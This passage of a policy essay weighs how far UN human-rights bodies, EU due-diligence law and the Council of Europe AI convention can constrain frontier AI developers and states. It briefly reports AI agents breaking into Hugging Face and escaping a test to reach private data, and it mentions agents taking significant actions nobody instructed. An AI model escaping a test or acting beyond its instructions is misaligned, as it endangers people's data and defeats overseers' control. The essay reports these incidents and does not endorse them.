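If the nurse won, the Human Rights Committee would publish conclusions in her favour, called "views", but it would not ban the model. States should take these views seriously, but nobody can enforce them like a court judgment. The Committee can ask a government to hold off while it considers a case, but it refused to do so in the French nuclear case.

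The European Court's judgments bind the states concerned, but they too leave a lot to governments. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the Court declared that Switzerland had violated the Convention and left it to work out the specific measures with the help of the Committee of Ministers, the body of European governments that supervises compliance. International IDEA still listed the case as in progress in April 2026, two years after the judgment. That pace may be tolerable for a climate policy that runs to 2050, but an AI developer could release several models in the same time.

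A state has a duty to protect life even when the remedies are weak. When the Human Rights Committee rejects a complaint because the complainant is not a victim, it leaves open whether the state acted lawfully. In the decision that rejected the Tahitians' complaint, the Committee repeated its earlier view that nuclear weapons are among the gravest dangers to human life. It could say something similar about advanced AI in a new general comment, or question a government about its AI laws at its regular review, without waiting for a victim.

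The duty's present requirements are reasonably clear for dangers supported by good evidence. A government that hosts frontier developers should set rules that fit the risk, supervise the companies, act on credible warnings, and keep models from giving terrorists serious help with weapons of mass destruction. It may owe some of this to people abroad. If it does nothing, it is probably already in breach of the duty to protect life, although there may be no court that can rule on it.

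The duty to protect is one of reasonable care that allows for cost and other priorities, so a state can fulfil it even if a disaster follows. The law does not clearly require a "cast iron" guarantee. For extinction, the evidence needed to determine what care is reasonable is still disputed. One government could accept the duty in full and conclude in good faith that it calls for better testing and an emergency plan, while another could see it as a reason to stop the training run.

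## Whether the Council can change what states and companies do

The Human Rights Council cannot make a government carry out its duty to protect life, but governments sometimes turn the Council's texts into national law. The Council's record on three older subjects (companies' responsibility for human rights, the right to a healthy environment, and autonomous weapons) gives some idea of how often that happens and how long it takes.

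### The Guiding Principles in national law

The Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles in June 2011, after John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, spent six years consulting governments, companies and campaigners about them. Under the principles, companies should practise due diligence but are not obliged to.

France was the first country to make due diligence a general legal duty, after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Most of them were garment workers who made clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and members of parliament took the idea of due diligence from the Guiding Principles and spent four years getting it into law. Since March 2017, a company with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, has had to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses in its own operations and those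 of its suppliers. In the first full judgment, in December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan after a trade union sued over the treatment of undocumented workers at La Poste's subcontractors.

Germany's 2016 action plan asked large companies to adopt human-rights due diligence voluntarily. When the government surveyed them in 2020, fewer than one in five were doing it adequately. That result is probably the best evidence of what the Guiding Principles achieve without a law to enforce them. Parliament then passed a supply-chain act, in force since 2023, with fines of up to 2% of turnover for the largest companies.

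The EU followed with a directive that took effect in July 2024 and covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. In August 2025, in a joint statement on trade, the EU promised the United States that it would try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic business. That December, EU negotiators agreed to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the common rules on civil liability and give companies until 2029 to comply. Germany's government also moved to weaken its own act. Türk told a UN forum in November 2025 that some governments were rolling back such laws, which he called "worrying", UN News reported. He did not name any of the laws.

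Even the stronger versions of these laws fit AI developers badly. The number of employees is a poor guide to the harm an AI company could do. Mistral, the best-known French developer, had fewer than a thousand employees in 2025, so the French act did not apply to it. The EU directive also covers little of what customers do with a product after they buy it, although under the Guiding Principles a developer should care whether a welfare agency uses its model to cut off people's benefits unfairly.

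The Council has also tried to write a binding treaty on companies. In June 2014 it voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and the EU's members on the Council voted against. Türk still supports the talks, which have gone on for twelve years.

### A new right in under four years

On 8 October 2021 the Council recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. Nobody voted against, and China, India, Japan and Russia abstained. The General Assembly recognised the same right in July 2022 by 161 votes to none, with 8 abstentions. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice treated the right as essential to the enjoyment of other human rights.

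That is very fast for international law, though the preparation had taken much longer. More than 150 countries already recognised some version of the right in their constitutions, laws or regional treaties, so the sponsors were asking most countries to endorse something they had already accepted. The Council had also appointed an independent expert on the subject in 2012, who worked out what states' duties would be before the governments voted.

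It is harder to show that anybody behaves differently as a result. The Council did not tell any state to cut its emissions. The General Assembly's resolution is not binding, as the United States said when it voted in favour. The right to a healthy environment gives lawyers another argument in climate cases, and a judge who wants to rule against a government can now cite the International Court of Justice. This helps people who can get to court, but it does not compel a government that is willing to ignore it.

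### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, then the Council's expert on unlawful killings, presented a report on lethal autonomous robots, which are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. Heyns asked every state to declare a moratorium on testing, producing and using them until governments had agreed on international rules.

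Heyns's proposal is the closest precedent for Türk's demands. He relied on the right to life to argue that governments should stop a dangerous technology before it was widely used. The Council debated his report but did not adopt the moratorium. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with rules on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, agreed to discuss the technology, and the first talks followed in May 2014.

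There were good reasons to move the issue to the weapons convention, which deals with the law of war and includes the main military powers. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule, whereas the Council could have adopted a moratorium by majority vote. That moratorium would not have been binding, and the states building the weapons would probably have ignored it.

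The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding one concluded by the end of 2026.

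About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting treaty negotiations at once. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

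The talks have made some progress. The government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes, and their new mandate is to develop one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But more than thirteen years after Heyns's report, the weapons he wanted to stop remain legal to build. The Office was still making his case before the conference, warning that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibited them.

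Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, where no single country could block them. Governments banned anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. The method suits a weapon that many countries own, because each country that joins gives up its own stock. It suits frontier AI less well, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out the governments of most frontier developers.

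### Why the cases came out differently

Much of the difference depends on what each proposal would have required powerful states to give up. A government could vote for the right to a healthy environment without closing any coal plants. Heyns's moratorium would have denied a weapon to the states that most wanted it. Due diligence put most of its costs on companies, and the EU cut its directive back after businesses and the American government complained. Binding limits on frontier AI would fall mainly on the United States and China, so in this respect they resemble the limits on autonomous weapons.

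It also helped that French legislators had a legal text to work from after Rana Plaza, because Ruggie had already worked out due diligence and the Council had endorsed it. The Office's June 2026 report could help in the same way with everyday AI, since a legislator who wants public bodies to assess AI before they buy it can take much of the wording from there. Nobody has written an equivalent for Türk's guarantee, because governments have not agreed how safe a frontier model must be. A parliament that had to act quickly after an AI disaster would find plenty of UN advice on biased welfare systems but very little on when to stop a training run.

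A text is not enough by itself, as the weapons experts found in November. Somebody has to be able to enforce it, and in the French case a trade union had the right to sue. Courts are already putting pressure on technology companies without the Council's help. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. A week later, in an unrelated case about deceptive statements on privacy and other matters, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. No court has decided the claims against OpenAI, and Meta says it will appeal. Still, a penalty of that size gives a company a much stronger reason to change its conduct than a resolution does.

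Countries can also adopt ideas that UN experts support without crediting them. The Council's expert group on business wanted AI providers to bear the burden of proof. In October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales proposed a similar rule for product liability, which it would extend to AI systems. Where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain, a court would presume the product defective unless the producer showed otherwise. The bulletin mentions no UN influence on the proposal, and English lawyers could easily have reached it on their own.

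The last difference is time. The table shows how long each process took and when the Council's October 2026 AI resolution would produce a similar result at the same speed.

| Starting point | Later result | Time taken | Same interval from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy environment resolution, October 2021 | International Court's opinion, July 2025 | 3 years 9 months | July 2030 |
| Guiding Principles, June 2011 | French act, March 2017 | 5 years 9 months | July 2032 |
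| Guiding Principles, June 2011 | EU directive in force, July 2024 | 13 years 1 month | November 2039 |
| Heyns's report, May 2013 | Mandate to develop an instrument, November 2026 | 13 years 6 months | April 2040 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The shortest of these processes takes about four years, so AI could change as much again before a process that started now would finish.

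The comparison is a little unfair to the Council, which adopted its first long paragraph on AI in July 2023. Counting from then, the French interval would end in April 2029. Legislators also don't have to wait for the Council. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024. But while a law on biased hiring tools that takes effect in 2032 will still help job applicants in 2033, a safety guarantee may be useless if it comes after somebody has built the dangerous system.

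### Who answered Türk

The United States and China said a great deal about AI in the week of Türk's open letter, but they were responding to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called on 12 September 2026 for the industry to pace its work. President Trump and other Republicans opposed a slowdown the next day, before Türk sent his letter. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a way to preserve American superiority, and China's foreign ministry asked for cooperation instead of confrontation, according to the Greek site Newsbeast. That weekend, China's intelligence chief warned that foreign powers could use AI to destabilise the country, as insider.gr's *Έκκληση για επείγουσα δράση απέναντι σε «πρωτοφανείς κινδύνους» που εγείρει η AI* reports.

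No developer or host government appears to have answered Türk's letter in public. Arab News' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) covered the letter, Amodei's proposal and his competitors' support for that proposal, but recorded no reply to Türk. The article appeared the day Türk released the letter, so the lack of a reply there proves little. A government may have written to him privately, but there is no sign that the letter changed a policy.

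Some later American measures resemble what Türk asked for. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. A week later three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. According to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, the practices cover training and evaluation as well as reporting. Türk had asked for compulsory reports on incidents in testing, but companies are free to ignore the American measures, which therefore leave out the most important part of his version. The simplest explanation for the overlap is that American officials and Türk were reacting to the same incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

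### The Council among other forums

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an accord on advanced AI with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. That list includes neither human rights nor a role for the UN. An external auditor might still protect people's lives, but the agreement as described gives the public no right to complain and does not specify what the auditor should do about discrimination.

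The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the scientific panel in August 2025. It listed the protection of human rights among the Dialogue's subjects, along with safe systems, gaps in capacity and open-source software, but it gave the Council no formal part in either body.

The Council is therefore one of several forums where governments discuss AI. It does not control the others, but it could influence them. The Dialogue meets in May 2027, a month before the Council's debate on AI and the global AI summit in Geneva. Diplomats from the same missions will attend several of these meetings, and wording they accept at one is easier to propose at the next. The Council could also take the panel's findings on a topic such as cyberattacks and ask what states owe people in light of them. This would be useful, and no other UN forum has it as its main task. But governments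 that object to binding rules in one forum will usually object to them in the others.

### A binding treaty with one party

Europe already has a binding treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states and the parent body of the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from both the EU and the Human Rights Council. Countries outside Europe may join the convention.

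The convention requires each party to have measures that keep AI consistent with human rights, provide oversight and ensure that somebody is accountable for harm. These measures should vary with the "severity and probability" of the harm (Council of Europe, 2024). Likelihood is therefore a factor, unlike in the severity test in the Guiding Principles, but the convention does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Each party must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but may decide that none do.

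A binding treaty would make laws harder to reverse. The EU could cut back its due-diligence directive without breaking a promise to other states, because the Guiding Principles are not legally binding. If a party to the AI convention repealed its AI law without replacing it, the other parties could accuse it of a breach. Courts in some countries could also apply parts of the convention directly. But the convention creates no court, and the parties would supervise it mainly through reports and meetings.

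The exemptions remove much of what matters for frontier AI:

- *Private companies.* A party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it may either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the rules, and Ukraine the other measures.
- *National security and defence.* Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, although other human-rights law still covers them. National defence is outside the convention altogether.
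- *Research.* The convention does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption would exclude the training of a dangerous model inside a laboratory, which is the stage Türk most wants to control. The exception for testing might cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face, if agents that escaped from a test reached people's private data. But a government would probably learn of this only after the escape, unless it had treated the test as risky from the start.

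Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, found the convention's principles so broad and "fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anybody could enforce them. She is right about the exemptions, but the broad wording is more defensible because a state can settle the details in its own legislation, as the EU has done. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the convention's treatment of public authorities and private companies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

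The convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 its 21 signatories included Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU's ratification, in May 2026, does not count towards the three because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

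The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so ratifying the convention adds little to the duties of a developer in Paris, who must already follow the Act. The treaty would do more in a country that has signed it but has no comparable law. Ratification by the United States would matter most, but signing does not oblige the country to ratify, and the administration's opposition to outside rules makes that unlikely. Even if it ratified, the United States could choose "other appropriate measures" for its companies instead of applying the convention to them.

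### Money and staff

The Council depends on Türk's Office to carry out much of what it orders, and the Office is short of money. In December 2025 Türk said the Office was in "survival mode". It had about $90 million less than it needed that year, and about 300 of its staff had lost their jobs.

The shortage has already delayed work that the Council considered urgent. In February 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, but that summer the investigators still could not start because the UN lacked the cash. The AI work has gone better so far. The Office published its study of states' duties in June 2026, within a year of the Council's request. It still has to hold a meeting on technology before the Council's early 2027 session and produce the report that the October resolution calls for. Both will probably go ahead, because a legal study costs far less than a field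 investigation. But each new request about AI competes for staff with investigations in places where people are being killed now, and it would be sensible for a High Commissioner to put those investigations first.

Checking a frontier model requires engineers who can find out what it is able to do, expensive computers to run it on, and either a legal right of access or the developer's consent. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff for this work. The Office employs mainly lawyers and human-rights officers. Its B-Tech project, which began in 2019, advises technology companies on the Guiding Principles. The Office has not published a test of any frontier model.

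Türk has not claimed this role for his Office. His letter asks host governments to arrange independent checks by technically competent people, who could come from a national institute or an organisation such as METR. The Office could help the checkers decide what to look for, such as whether a failure would cut off water to people with no other supply.

It could also advise governments that have no AI institute. In November 2025 Türk announced a helpdesk on business and human rights for governments, companies and civil society. A health ministry in a poor country could ask the helpdesk what to put in a contract for diagnostic software. The ministry would have to ask someone else whether the model behind that software could be used to attack the hospital's network.
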